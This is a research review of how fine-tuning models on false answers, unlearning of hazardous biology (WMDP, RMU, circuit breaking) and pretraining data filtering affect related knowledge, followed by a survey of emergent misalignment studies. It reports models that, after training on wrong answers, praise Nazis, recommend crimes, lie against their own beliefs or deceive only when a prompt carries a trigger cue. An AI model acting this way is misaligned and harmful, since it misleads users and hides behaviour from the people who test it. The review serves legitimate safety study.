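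Another of their experiments gives more reason to think the damage is general. They trained models on 100 false facts at once from an existing collection, CounterFact, and tested them on facts that shared no entities with the false ones. The 9-billion-parameter model lost 89.9% of the facts it had known, and the 31-billion-parameter model lost 76.5%. With false facts from a second collection, the larger model lost only 9.3%. This wide range, along with the low error rates that Vaugrante and colleagues found outside the trivia subject they had falsified, suggests that the damage depends heavily on the details of the training.

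Training on true statements can cause forgetting too. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 true facts it didn't, such as the capitals of little-known places. They then tested it on other facts it had known well. Accuracy peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unfamiliar facts. When they trained it only on facts it already knew, accuracy ended at 96%. Two larger models, with seven and eight billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points lower when the training included unfamiliar facts.

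Accuracy fell more on facts that a model knew less firmly. In the smallest model, it fell from about 64% to 43% on facts the model had answered correctly under some prompts but not others. Models may often know specialised medical facts this unreliably, which would make the answer to the student's question more vulnerable than a test of famous facts would suggest.

Biomedical facts show a similar pattern. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to match 400 biological terms with their correct official codes. The model already knew 43 codes before training, 22 of which were in the training data. It got 24 of the 43 wrong at some point during training. At any given stage, the 22 codes in the training data were about 90% less likely to go wrong than the 21 left out.

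That is a tiny sample, and the count includes codes that the model got wrong after one pass and right again after the next. The codes are also arbitrary numbers that share a format, which may make them easy to confuse. Still, the model lost correct answers even though the training data contained no false ones.

A developer should expect some forgetting from any narrow training on unfamiliar material. It is less certain how much more a model forgets when the material contradicts what it already knows. Clemente and colleagues found that contradictory facts caused far more forgetting than new facts in small models. But in Tian and Rizoiu's comparison, training on false statements about capital cities lowered a general benchmark score hardly more than training on true ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found benchmark scores almost unchanged after training on single false claims.

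These results may conflict less than they seem to. Broad benchmarks could miss the damage that contradictions do to nearby facts. Clemente and colleagues tested individual facts that small models had only recently learned, where damage shows up more easily. FACTPROP tests individual facts in modern models, so rerunning it with true answers in the 150 question-answer pairs would help settle the matter.

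Repeating a fact the model knows would still differ from teaching it a new one, so a fair test would need three copies of the model. One would be trained on a familiar fact, one on an unfamiliar true fact, and one on a claim that contradicts what the model knows. Comparing the first two copies would show how much damage comes from learning something new, and comparing the last two would show how much comes from contradiction.

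### Holding the other answers in place

Replay, which means adding old examples to the training data, repairs some of the damage. When Zucchet and colleagues mixed biographies of the original people into the fine-tuning data, the model's knowledge still dropped sharply at the start but then partly recovered. A developer who stopped training as soon as the model had learned the false answers might stop before the recovery.

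The choice of old examples also matters. Zhang and colleagues' method, PopAnchor, selects questions with popular answers and penalises the model for changing its response to them:

loss = loss on the training examples + 0.1 × (total change in response to the chosen questions)

The second term compares the probabilities the original and updated models give to each possible next token. It works much like the penalty that Yao and colleagues used in unlearning. The chosen questions come from parts of the network with no path to the facts under test. These are the flip rates for the 9-billion-parameter model, with 100 questions in each set:

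| Steps from the changed fact | No protected questions | Random questions | Popular questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.9% | 82.0% | 81.1% |
| 2 | 79.6% | 75.8% | 66.1% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 75.0% | 69.5% |
| 4 | 76.3% | 71.6% | 63.4% |
| 5 | 74.6% | 71.9% | 63.9% |

Popular questions reduced the average flip rate from 79.8% to 68.0%, and even five of them helped. They also protected facts they had no direct connection with, which is encouraging because a developer can't list every neighbouring fact worth keeping. But the model still got about two thirds of the facts wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Popular questions did hardly better than random ones at protecting facts one step from the changed fact, where the student's question might fall.

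Kaplan and colleagues prevented much more of the forgetting with a related method, self-distillation. They first trained the model briefly on familiar facts so that it learned the question format, and saved a copy. They then trained it on the full mixture while penalising it for departing from the saved copy's probabilities. Accuracy on well-known facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well. LoRA also helped only a little, leaving accuracy at 83%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

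A developer would have to change self-distillation before using it with false answers. The saved copy still gives the correct answer about the restricted toxin, so the penalty would discourage the false one. The developer could apply the penalty only to questions outside the topic, as PopAnchor does, but would then have to decide where the topic ends. Kaplan and colleagues tested self-distillation only on facts that were new to the model.

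They also tried training only the attention layers. In the smallest model this preserved 93% accuracy on well-known facts, but the model learned just 1% of the unfamiliar ones, so it would be a poor way to teach false answers. It also doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its existing knowledge, since Zhang and colleagues updated only attention layers and their models still forgot a great deal.

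It is unclear whether any of these methods restores access to facts the model still stores or teaches it lost facts again. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* interprets forgetting as lost access, because the model still gave a fairly high probability to a statement of each forgotten fact. But this evidence is indirect, and the study did not show that anyone could recover the answers. Testing the model on the same facts that were replayed can't settle the question. A better test would be to retrain the model on half of the forgotten facts and ask about the other half. If those answers also returned, the model had probably kept those facts.

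## What happens to ordinary biology when hazardous biology is targeted

Researchers often test unlearning on hazardous biology, which is closer to the medical student's subject than capital cities or invented people are. Most of their methods suppress or scramble knowledge rather than teach a false version of it, but one team has also trained models on false biology.

### A stand-in for weapons knowledge

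Publishing a test of real weapons knowledge would be dangerous, so researchers use a substitute. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The answers are not dangerous in themselves, but someone with dangerous knowledge would probably know them. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions.

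Some of those questions are also ordinary biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes one about which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a student of gene therapy might need to answer. Unlearning would therefore deprive honest users of some knowledge even if it affected only the targeted material.

WMDP-Bio scores can also overstate what a model knows. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three models the answer options without the questions, the models still chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. Always picking the longest option scores 46%. They therefore removed 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868. They also built a second version of the test that shows the model one answer at a time and compares the probability it gives to each.

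An overall MMLU score can hide damage to biology because only four of the test's 57 subjects are biology, by O'Brien and colleagues' count. Che and colleagues reported that a set of unlearned models lost little on MMLU, but Rinberg and colleagues found that the same models did much worse on questions close to the target.

### Measuring the loss at each distance

Rinberg and colleagues used a language model to reduce the WMDP-Bio questions to 584 topics. For each topic their search system retrieved the 1,000 closest Wikipedia articles, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five multiple-choice questions about each article. Many articles were close to several topics, so the final set has 352,961 different questions. The ripple curve is the average loss of accuracy at each distance:

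R(x) = average of [U(θ, c′) − U(θ′, c′)] over all topics c′ at distance x from a target

θ is the original model, θ′ is the model after unlearning, and U is the share of questions about a topic that a model answers correctly. If the original model gets 70% right at some distance and the unlearned model gets 55%, the curve's value at that distance is 15 percentage points.

The researchers measured distance by comparing numerical summaries of the articles and by an article's rank in the search results. For the influenza B virus, the first ten results include influenza A, results 50 to 100 include the rhinoviruses that cause colds, and results 250 to 500 include herd immunity and DNA sequencing. Articles beyond 500 are unrelated to the virus.

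They tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model with eight billion parameters. All eight did most damage near the target, and with nearly all of them accuracy recovered further away. The methods differed in how much was lost and how far the loss reached:

| Method | What the training does | Loss near the target | Loss further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Makes hazardous text less probable and retain data more probable | Accuracy more than 25% below the original | Steep and persistent |
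| TAR | Prepares the model to resist attempts to restore the knowledge | Accuracy more than 25% below the original | Steep and persistent |
| ELM | Makes the model imitate one that doesn't know the topic | Pronounced | Shrinks smoothly with distance |
| RR (circuit breaking) | Turns activations for hazardous text in unrelated directions | More moderate | Close to none |
| PB&J | Alters activations by mathematical projection | More moderate | Close to none |

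After GradDiff or TAR, a model that used to answer 70% of questions about the target topics correctly would answer fewer than 53% correctly. In an earlier version of their study, Rinberg and colleagues found that these losses continued well past the fiftieth-ranked article. For influenza B, that range would include the common cold.

The student might be affected even without asking about a neighbouring topic, because the 584 target topics include not only ricin, botulinum toxin and nerve agents but also atropine, which doctors use to treat nerve-agent poisoning. The researchers turned hazard questions into topics, and this put an antidote at distance zero. A developer who drew up a restricted topic in the same way could easily include an antidote too.

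### How far to trust the curves

The curves probably exaggerate the damage at long distances. The average question appears at nearly eight different distances, because one article can be the third closest to one target and the six-hundredth closest to another. The training aimed at all the targets at once, so some of the loss plotted at rank 600 comes from articles that are close to another target. Rinberg and colleagues kept these repeats for simplicity. Counting each article only at its shortest distance would probably make the curves fall faster.

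The position of the correct answers could also distort the results, since about 82% of them are option B or C. The researchers argue that this doesn't affect the curves because both models see the same questions, but that holds only if unlearning leaves the model's preference among letters unchanged. A model that had lost all its knowledge would score 10% if it always chose A and 44% if it always chose C. Shuffling the options would remove the problem.

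Other checks were more encouraging. The researchers asked paid online workers which of two topics was closer to a target. The workers agreed with the search ranking 85% to 97% of the time when one topic was among the ten nearest and the other was distant, but only at chance level when both were distant, so the broad bands are more reliable than exact ranks. The workers also found questions about distant topics no easier than questions about near ones, so the curves probably don't just reflect difficulty.

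Rinberg and colleagues repeated the ELM test on three other models, Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B and the larger Yi 34B, and found nearly identical curves. They repeated the test of another method, RMU, only on Zephyr. They suggest that the ripple effect depends on the unlearning method and not on the model. That is a strong conclusion to draw mostly from one method, but if it is right, nobody can predict the curve for false answers from the curves for these eight methods, and someone would have to measure it.

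Accuracy also changed with the amount of training. Across eight points during unlearning, it fell steadily under RMU, while under ELM and GradDiff it dropped and then partly recovered. Methods that caused more forgetting close to the target also tended to cause more at ranks 50 and 500, so a developer's choice of method partly determines how much the model forgets overall.

### Why near neighbours survive better than the target

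Rinberg and colleagues also found that unlearned models did far worse on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same topics. From there, accuracy rises more gradually as topics get further from the target. This is consistent with damage being greatest near the target, because the ripple curve starts with the new questions.

In the earlier version of the study, which had about a seventh as many questions, the drop looked more abrupt than gradual. Whether a topic was in WMDP predicted the loss better than its distance did.

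Rinberg and colleagues suggest that unlearning suppresses particular phrasings and leaves the underlying concepts largely intact. They add that some supposed neighbours share only a word with the targeted topic, such as "mole", which is a unit in chemistry and an animal in zoology. Those neighbours would survive even if unlearning removed a whole concept.

Another possible explanation is that the model loses particular facts rather than particular phrasings. WMDP comes with 24,453 scientific papers as examples of hazardous text, including papers that were sources for its questions. A model trained to forget such papers might lose their specialised details but keep the more general facts found in Wikipedia. Rewording the WMDP questions without changing the facts they test would separate the two explanations.

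Either way, this helps the student more than the developer, since a misuser could get answers to nearby hazardous questions. Training on false answers may have broader effects, since the models that Vaugrante and colleagues trained on false trivia also gave wrong answers to new questions in the chosen subject. Suppressing the contents of particular papers may not generalize in this way.

### A random vector and a random label

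RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, is the method that most resembles training on random errors. Li and colleagues introduced it alongside WMDP. Before training, the developer picks a random list of numbers, u, and multiplies it by a constant c to make it large. Training then adjusts some of the model's layers to reduce:

loss = ‖h_new(hazardous text) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h_new(retain text) − h_old(retain text)‖²

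Here h_old and h_new are the activations at one layer before and during training, and ‖ ‖² means squaring each difference and adding up the results. The first term moves the activations for hazardous text towards the random list. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the activations for harmless text where they were.

Suppose the layer had only two activations. A hazardous passage about the restricted toxin produces (2, 1) and c·u is (6, 8), so the first term is 4² + 7² = 65. Training moves the activations towards (6, 8), which gives the later layers no information about toxins. A harmless passage about the related toxin produces (2.1, 1.2). A change that moves (2, 1) towards (6, 8) will probably move these activations too, unless the retain data include similar text.

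WMDP provides 66,360 general biology papers as retain data, filtered by keyword to exclude papers on the topics of the hazard questions. The filter keeps out hazardous material, but it may also remove the harmless papers most similar to it, and the student's question is about that kind of material.

Like a random label, u is unrelated to the text, so the model can't learn anything false about the toxin from it. But random labels vary between examples, whereas RMU uses the same u for every hazardous passage. The model can therefore satisfy the first term with one rule, producing u whenever the text looks hazardous. In this respect u is more like a consistent error, and the damage depends on which passages the model treats as hazardous.

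RMU also differs from training on false labels in its effect on the model's replies. Its loss doesn't refer to any answer, so the model is more likely to write something garbled or uninformed than to name the wrong antidote with confidence. A multiple-choice test counts both as errors, but the student would have a better chance of noticing the first.

Of the eight methods, ELM is probably the closest to training a model to give substitute answers, since it teaches the model to write as if it had never learned the topic. Its curve is therefore some evidence about the effects of training on vague answers. It is much weaker evidence about training on false answers, which could also lead the model to repeat a specific mistake on neighbouring topics.

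### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning hazardous biology. They filtered the training text with a list of 6,178 terms, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. Their weak filter used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%.

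The list is imprecise. It includes "memory b cells" and "complement activation", which are ordinary immunology terms. In one test on labelled documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

The scores below come from the *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* model page of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that took part in the work. A model that guessed would score about 25% on each test.

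| Model | WMDP-Bio, guessable questions removed | WMDP-Bio, options scored separately | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 55.75% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 55.78% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.90% |
| Unfiltered, then circuit breaking | 29.49% | 29.09% | 43.61% | 50.50% |

Filtering removed much of the hazardous knowledge and hardly changed the general scores, whereas circuit breaking lowered the score on HellaSwag, the test of everyday reasoning, by five points. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the project, the team says it was surprised that discarding about a tenth of the data did so little harm. They now think filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

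A small drop in the overall MMLU score could hide a large loss in biology. The strong filter lowered MMLU by 1.71 points. If all subjects were the same size and the whole loss fell on the four biology subjects, each would have lost about 24 points, most of what such a weak model knew about them. The weak filter lowered MMLU by only 0.10 points, which leaves far less room for hidden damage unless gains in other subjects offset it. O'Brien and colleagues scored high-school and college biology separately because of this risk, but their claim that filtering caused no apparent harm is about abilities outside biology.

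A filtered model can still use information supplied in the prompt. In one test, models answered 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers, with the relevant abstract included in the prompt. The filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one, but models with circuit breaking often failed even though the prompt contained the answer. A student could therefore make up for a gap in a filtered model by pasting in a textbook page, but that might not work on a model whose training disrupts its processing of text that resembles hazardous biology.

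Circuit breaking seems to have suppressed the knowledge without erasing it. Further training on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking on WMDP scores, and such text is very unlikely to have taught the model the missing facts. The same training did not raise the filtered models' scores. Neighbouring knowledge lost through circuit breaking might also be recoverable.

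### Training on false biology

O'Brien and colleagues expected a model taught false biology to be even safer than one that knew nothing. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite WMDP's collection of hazardous papers into a version with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and a radically altered version full of references to school-level cell biology. They added these papers to the final training stage of strongly filtered models.

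Training on the false papers had no convincing advantage over filtering alone. When the researchers later fine-tuned the models on real hazardous papers, those trained on false papers regained hazardous knowledge slightly more slowly on one multiple-choice measure. On the other tests the false papers didn't help, and they often raised WMDP scores.

The strongly filtered model already scored 24.44% when the researchers compared options separately, no better than guessing, so its score had little room to fall. But that doesn't explain why scores rose. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers exposed the models to biology vocabulary, which helped them pick likely answers without factual knowledge. The rewritten papers might also have kept many true statements around the false ones.

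Their other explanation is that the falsehoods didn't fit together. Claude rewrote the papers one at a time, so the errors in one were unrelated to the errors in the next. Wang and colleagues, who had more success, generated all their documents from a single description. Krestnikov's results with small models also suggest that consistent errors displace the truth more effectively than inconsistent ones.

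The two experiments also measured success differently. Wang and colleagues checked whether a model wrote the false recipe, while O'Brien and colleagues checked whether it chose the correct answers to WMDP's multiple-choice questions. A multiple-choice score could miss a falsehood that users would see, as with the models of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues.

The rise in scores is weak evidence that false papers don't ruin a model's general knowledge of biology, because better guessing could hide a loss of facts. The models had also learned little hazardous biology before this training, so few of the false statements contradicted anything they knew. Retraining an ordinary chat model would overwrite facts it has already learned, and Clemente and colleagues found the worst damage in that case.

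A smaller experiment by O'Brien and colleagues comes closer to training on substitute answers. They trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on harmful replies that Claude had rewritten to be cooperative but incompetent. This mostly failed to protect the models against jailbreaks, whereas circuit breaking worked. Average scores on four general benchmarks stayed close to those of the other models. Such training apparently need not ruin a model's general abilities, but those averages could hide damage next to the harmful topics, as MMLU did for the unlearned models.

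EleutherAI has released both models trained on false papers, so anyone could use RippleBench to compare them with the strongly filtered model that was not trained on those papers. This would take little work and give a first measurement of how training on false biology affects knowledge of related topics. To reproduce the student's situation, though, researchers would have to train the unfiltered model on the same papers, because it has learned more of the facts that the papers contradict.

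## Whether training on wrong answers makes a model dishonest elsewhere

When an image classifier is trained on a cat mislabelled as an object, its training data contains only the image and the label, which don't show whether the annotator was tired or malicious. The classifier also only sorts images, so the annotator's motive has no other behaviour to affect. Research on label noise can therefore predict which wrong answers a network will repeat, but not whether it will become dishonest.

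*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes language models as learning to simulate many characters from their first training data. Developers then bring out and refine one of them, the helpful assistant. A person who confidently names the wrong antidote may be ignorant, joking or trying to kill someone, and each of these people would also write differently about other things. On this account, training a model to give false answers about toxins could change which character it simulates, and so change its answers about contracts too. Anthropic, which published the account, is confident that it captures an important part of how AI assistants behave, but less sure how complete it is.

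As a rough illustration, suppose a careful adviser is 999 times as likely as a malicious one to be the character behind a model's replies. The careful adviser would give a false answer about toxins with a probability of 0.01 and the malicious one with a probability of 0.5, so each such answer multiplies the odds that the adviser is malicious by 50. After three answers the odds are 125,000 to 999, or about 125 to 1. But a third character might lie about toxins as often as the malicious one and be honest about everything else. False answers about toxins can't distinguish between these two, however many there are. Only honest answers on other subjects can shift the odds towards the third character. Fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation, but training on false answers about toxins likewise does nothing to keep a model honest elsewhere.

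### From wrong answers to malice

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no mention of the flaws. Dubiński and colleagues, including Betley, write that the resulting models praised Nazis, lied when asked factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training data. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a set of general questions about 20% of the time.

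Betley's team also trained models on the same insecure code paired with requests for insecure code, for example for a security class. These models did not show broad misalignment on the general questions. The team suggested that the requests gave the assistant an innocent reason to write bad code. Since the code was identical, the apparent intent behind it seems to have mattered.

False answers about a toxin are closer to bad advice than to insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of training on bad advice in health, law, education, careers, personal finance and car maintenance, and on wrong answers in mathematics and science. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and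 then gave it 44 prompts on other topics. They counted a reply as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Training a model on wrong answers in any one of the subjects made it broadly misaligned, and training it on correct answers did not. The rates of misalignment were similar across subjects and higher than after training on insecure code. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

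Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for developers, who need false answers plausible enough to fool a misuser. But the scoring may explain the difference. Models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd or satirical replies, which the researchers classed as incoherent and did not count as misaligned.

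Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own replies and receives a score for each, had a similar effect. The researchers rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers without showing it examples of them. It then gave misaligned answers in many of the tests, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to characters such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona".

### A character or an easier solution

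The same team used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. This is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The team selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers. They then strengthened or weakened these features and watched how the model's behaviour changed.

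The feature with the strongest effect responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers call it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity also distinguished every misaligned model the researchers examined from every aligned one.

They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters during its original training. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens a character who gives bad advice, because that character makes those answers more probable and so lowers the training loss. This also strengthens the character's other habits.

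However, the model's falsehood and malice are partly separate. Strengthening the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire led to factual errors. It therefore seems possible for a model to give false answers without malice, even though ordinary training on wrong answers didn't produce such a model.

In 2026 Soligo and colleagues proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on a character. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the claim that harmful training moves a model more easily towards general misalignment (the broad solution) than towards bad behaviour confined to one subject (the narrow one). Dubiński and colleagues add that the two solutions correspond to different directions in the model's activations, and that fine-tuning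 reaches the broad one by default. A developer who wants false answers only about toxins would then need to penalise the broad solution during training.

The two explanations are compatible, since adopting a character could make the broad solution easy to learn. But they suggest different remedies. If the model is adopting a character, giving it an innocent reason for the false answers might help. If the broad solution is merely easier to learn, the developer could add correct answers on other subjects to the training data, so that misbehaving on those subjects raises the loss.

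In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute both explanations. They collected 822 real chatbot prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt's activations lay from the average for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, using twelve combinations of model and training data, and had a judge model rate how evil the replies were.

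After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful replies. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. When the researchers told models to act evil, this correlation varied widely between models and averaged −0.08. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil character, though a character that appears only in some contexts would still fit their results.

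The correlation overstates how well distance predicts harm for a single prompt, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer where the correlation was strongest. But the pattern held across many layers. For the medical student, the pattern suggests that malicious replies, like factual errors, would be most common near the restricted topic.

They also found evidence against a single internal direction for misalignment. When they removed the direction associated with insecure-code training from a model trained on bad medical advice, its share of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own direction cut the share to 1.3%. Developers therefore can't assume that a fix for one set of wrong answers will work for another.

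### Testing for lies

A model can be misaligned without being dishonest. If it recommends robbing a bank, it is giving terrible advice, but it may not be contradicting anything it represents as true. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested for lying more directly in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct, subtly wrong or severely wrong answers about programming, mathematics or medicine, then tested it with parts of the MASK benchmark, which counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts the model's own belief.

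In one group of MASK tests, the honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. For medicine, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. In a group of tests about spreading disinformation, the score was 71.2 after training on correct code and 36.8 after training on insecure code, but it was higher after wrong mathematics than after correct mathematics.

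The researchers also used DeceptionBench, which checks whether a model's final answer contradicts both its belief and its written reasoning. In one case, the model's reasoning warned that an advertisement was unethical, but its answer went ahead with it. The original model's deception rate was 26.9%. These are the rates after fine-tuning:

| Training subject | Correct answers | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
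|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Mathematics | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Medicine | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

All six sets of wrong answers led to more deception than correct answers in the same subject. Judging by the percentages, each model was tested on only about 180 cases, so most of the individual differences could be due to chance, except the 12-point increase from severely wrong medical answers. An overall effect is likely because all six differences are in the same direction, but the evidence that subtle errors increase deception is weaker.

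These experiments support the concern that training a model on wrong answers in one subject can make it lie about others. They don't isolate the effect of falsehood, because bad medical advice is also dangerous to the person who receives it. A fake recipe for a weapon may protect people, so a model might learn something different from it. But a false account that includes treatment would closely resemble bad medical advice. The effect may also depend on whether the model disbelieves its own false answers.

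### How many wrong answers it takes

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also mixed correct and wrong answers, keeping the total at 6,000. With health advice, GPT-4o showed mild misalignment once 25% of the answers were subtly wrong. With code, it took 75%. But the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad and the model still scored zero for misalignment, so a developer could use such a feature as an early warning.

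Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a larger dose study on GPT-4o. They used 6,000 examples at a time in programming, finance, health and law, with the share of correct answers ranging from 10% to 90%. They tested the models on new questions in the trained subject and on general questions designed to reveal misalignment. These are the results for finance:

| Wrong answers in training | Evil replies to general questions, after obvious errors | Evil replies to general questions, after subtle errors | Dangerous answers to finance questions, after obvious errors |
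|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% | about 72% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% | about 51% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | about 10% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Evil replies to general questions disappeared once half the training answers were correct. Dangerous finance advice disappeared only when three quarters were correct. Dangerous health advice fell similarly, from about 71% to 7%, as the share of obviously wrong training answers fell from 90% to 50%. The programming models gave no evil replies at any share of bad training code, even at 90%, when about half the code they wrote was poor or dangerous.

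The true threshold may be lower than one half. Each model answered every question with its most probable reply, so the test would miss harmful replies that came up only occasionally. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also reports mild misalignment after training with 25% wrong health answers, which suggests that the threshold depends on the subject and the test.

Hu, Wang and colleagues report a much lower threshold. They mixed wrong medical answers into an ordinary set of instructions and replies, and measured honesty with MASK. When 1% of the data was wrong answers, Qwen2.5 7B's honesty score was about a quarter lower than the original model's, and more than 30% lower than that of a control trained only on the ordinary data. The same share of wrong answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by only 8%.

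The DeceptionBench results were less clear. Llama's deception rate was 21.1% with 5% wrong answers, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%, compared with 25.7% for the control. Over much of this range, chance or details of the training evidently matter as much as the share of wrong answers. Training on 20% wrong answers barely changed Llama's MMLU score, which was 69.5% compared with 69.8% for the control.

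These thresholds are hard to apply to the toxin. Ouyang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong finance answers, so the correct ones directly opposed the wrong ones. The developer's correct answers would be about other subjects, so the model could learn to behave one way on toxins and another way on everything else.

### The kind of request matters

A developer might expect a model trained on false toxin answers to be less trustworthy about medicine than about distant subjects such as finance. Askin and colleagues tested how much the subject matters. They combined medicine, finance and sports with four tasks: giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising. For each of the 12 combinations, they trained a model on 4,100 misaligned replies, then tested that model on all 12.

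Misalignment spread more readily between subjects than between tasks, and it was usually highest when the test used the same task as the training. The choice of training task also had a large effect on the overall rate of misaligned replies. For OLMo 3 7B, another small model, the average rate ranged from 24.2% after training on summaries to 62.7% after training on tutoring, but only from 45.5% to 47.9% across training subjects.

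The researchers found the same pattern in an artificial language, where they could vary the similarity of subjects and tasks separately. In that language, misalignment also spread further from tasks that the model had learned well. If the same is true of natural language, training a chat model to answer questions wrongly could be especially risky, because chat models have been trained so much to answer questions.

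These results are compatible with the link between harm and distance from the training data, because the similarity of two prompts depends partly on the kind of request they make. Li, Dai and colleagues found that presenting the same content as code instead of advice roughly halved misalignment on average. Askin and colleagues found that advice and tutoring also affected each other strongly, and suggest that this is because both can tell a user directly what to do.

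The medical student's question shares both subject and task with the false toxin answers, so it is at high risk. A question about a contract shares only the task, but it could still get a dishonest answer. On a ripple curve based on subject alone, factual knowledge might recover with distance while dishonesty continues across the whole range, so the curve would not show the effect of the shared task. Honesty tests should cover many subjects and other tasks.

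The room for harm also varies by prompt. A request for advice on a risky investment, for example, leaves more room for a harmful reply than a request to summarise a passage of mathematics. Askin and colleagues had a model rate how much room for harm each prompt left before seeing any replies, and the prompts with higher ratings generally drew more misaligned answers. Trivia questions with one short answer might therefore make a model look safer than it is.

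### Harm that appears only with the right cue

Adding correct answers on other subjects to the training data may only teach a model when to behave badly, instead of keeping it honest outside the restricted topic. Dubiński and colleagues call the result conditional misalignment, meaning emergent misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. In their fish-recipe experiment, it appeared when questions mentioned fishing or the sea. They found it after three different attempts to prevent or repair emergent misalignment.

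They first diluted insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On general questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. The researchers then added an instruction to format the answer as Python text, which made the prompt resemble the code data. With this cue, the rate rose to 25.0% for the model trained on 90% insecure code and was still 22.3% for the one trained on 20%, so dilution did little to reduce the harm when the cue was present.

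Next, they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations, which worked better. After all 10,000, when the coding cue was present, only 0.41% of answers were misaligned, though that was still about ten times the rate without it. The model also did as well as the original on TruthfulQA. Later training on good examples may therefore remove most of the harm but leave a small amount that standard tests miss.

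Other researchers have reported faster repairs. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues cut misalignment to 0.1% with only 35 short training steps on secure code, and to 0.5% with correct health answers. Askin and colleagues found that good examples from almost any subject and task could restore good behaviour. Neither result rules out harm that depends on a cue. Quick recovery may also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models seemed to recover almost immediately largely because the good and bad replies differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

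In the third method, inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it acceptable, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. If the false answers look like obedience to that instruction, they should be weaker evidence of a malicious character.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this with false trivia, in an experiment close to the developer's aim. They collected 6,000 trivia questions with confident wrong answers, such as that Mars is the eleventh planet from the Sun. The instruction was to answer trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully and helpfully. They then asked the model general questions on other subjects.

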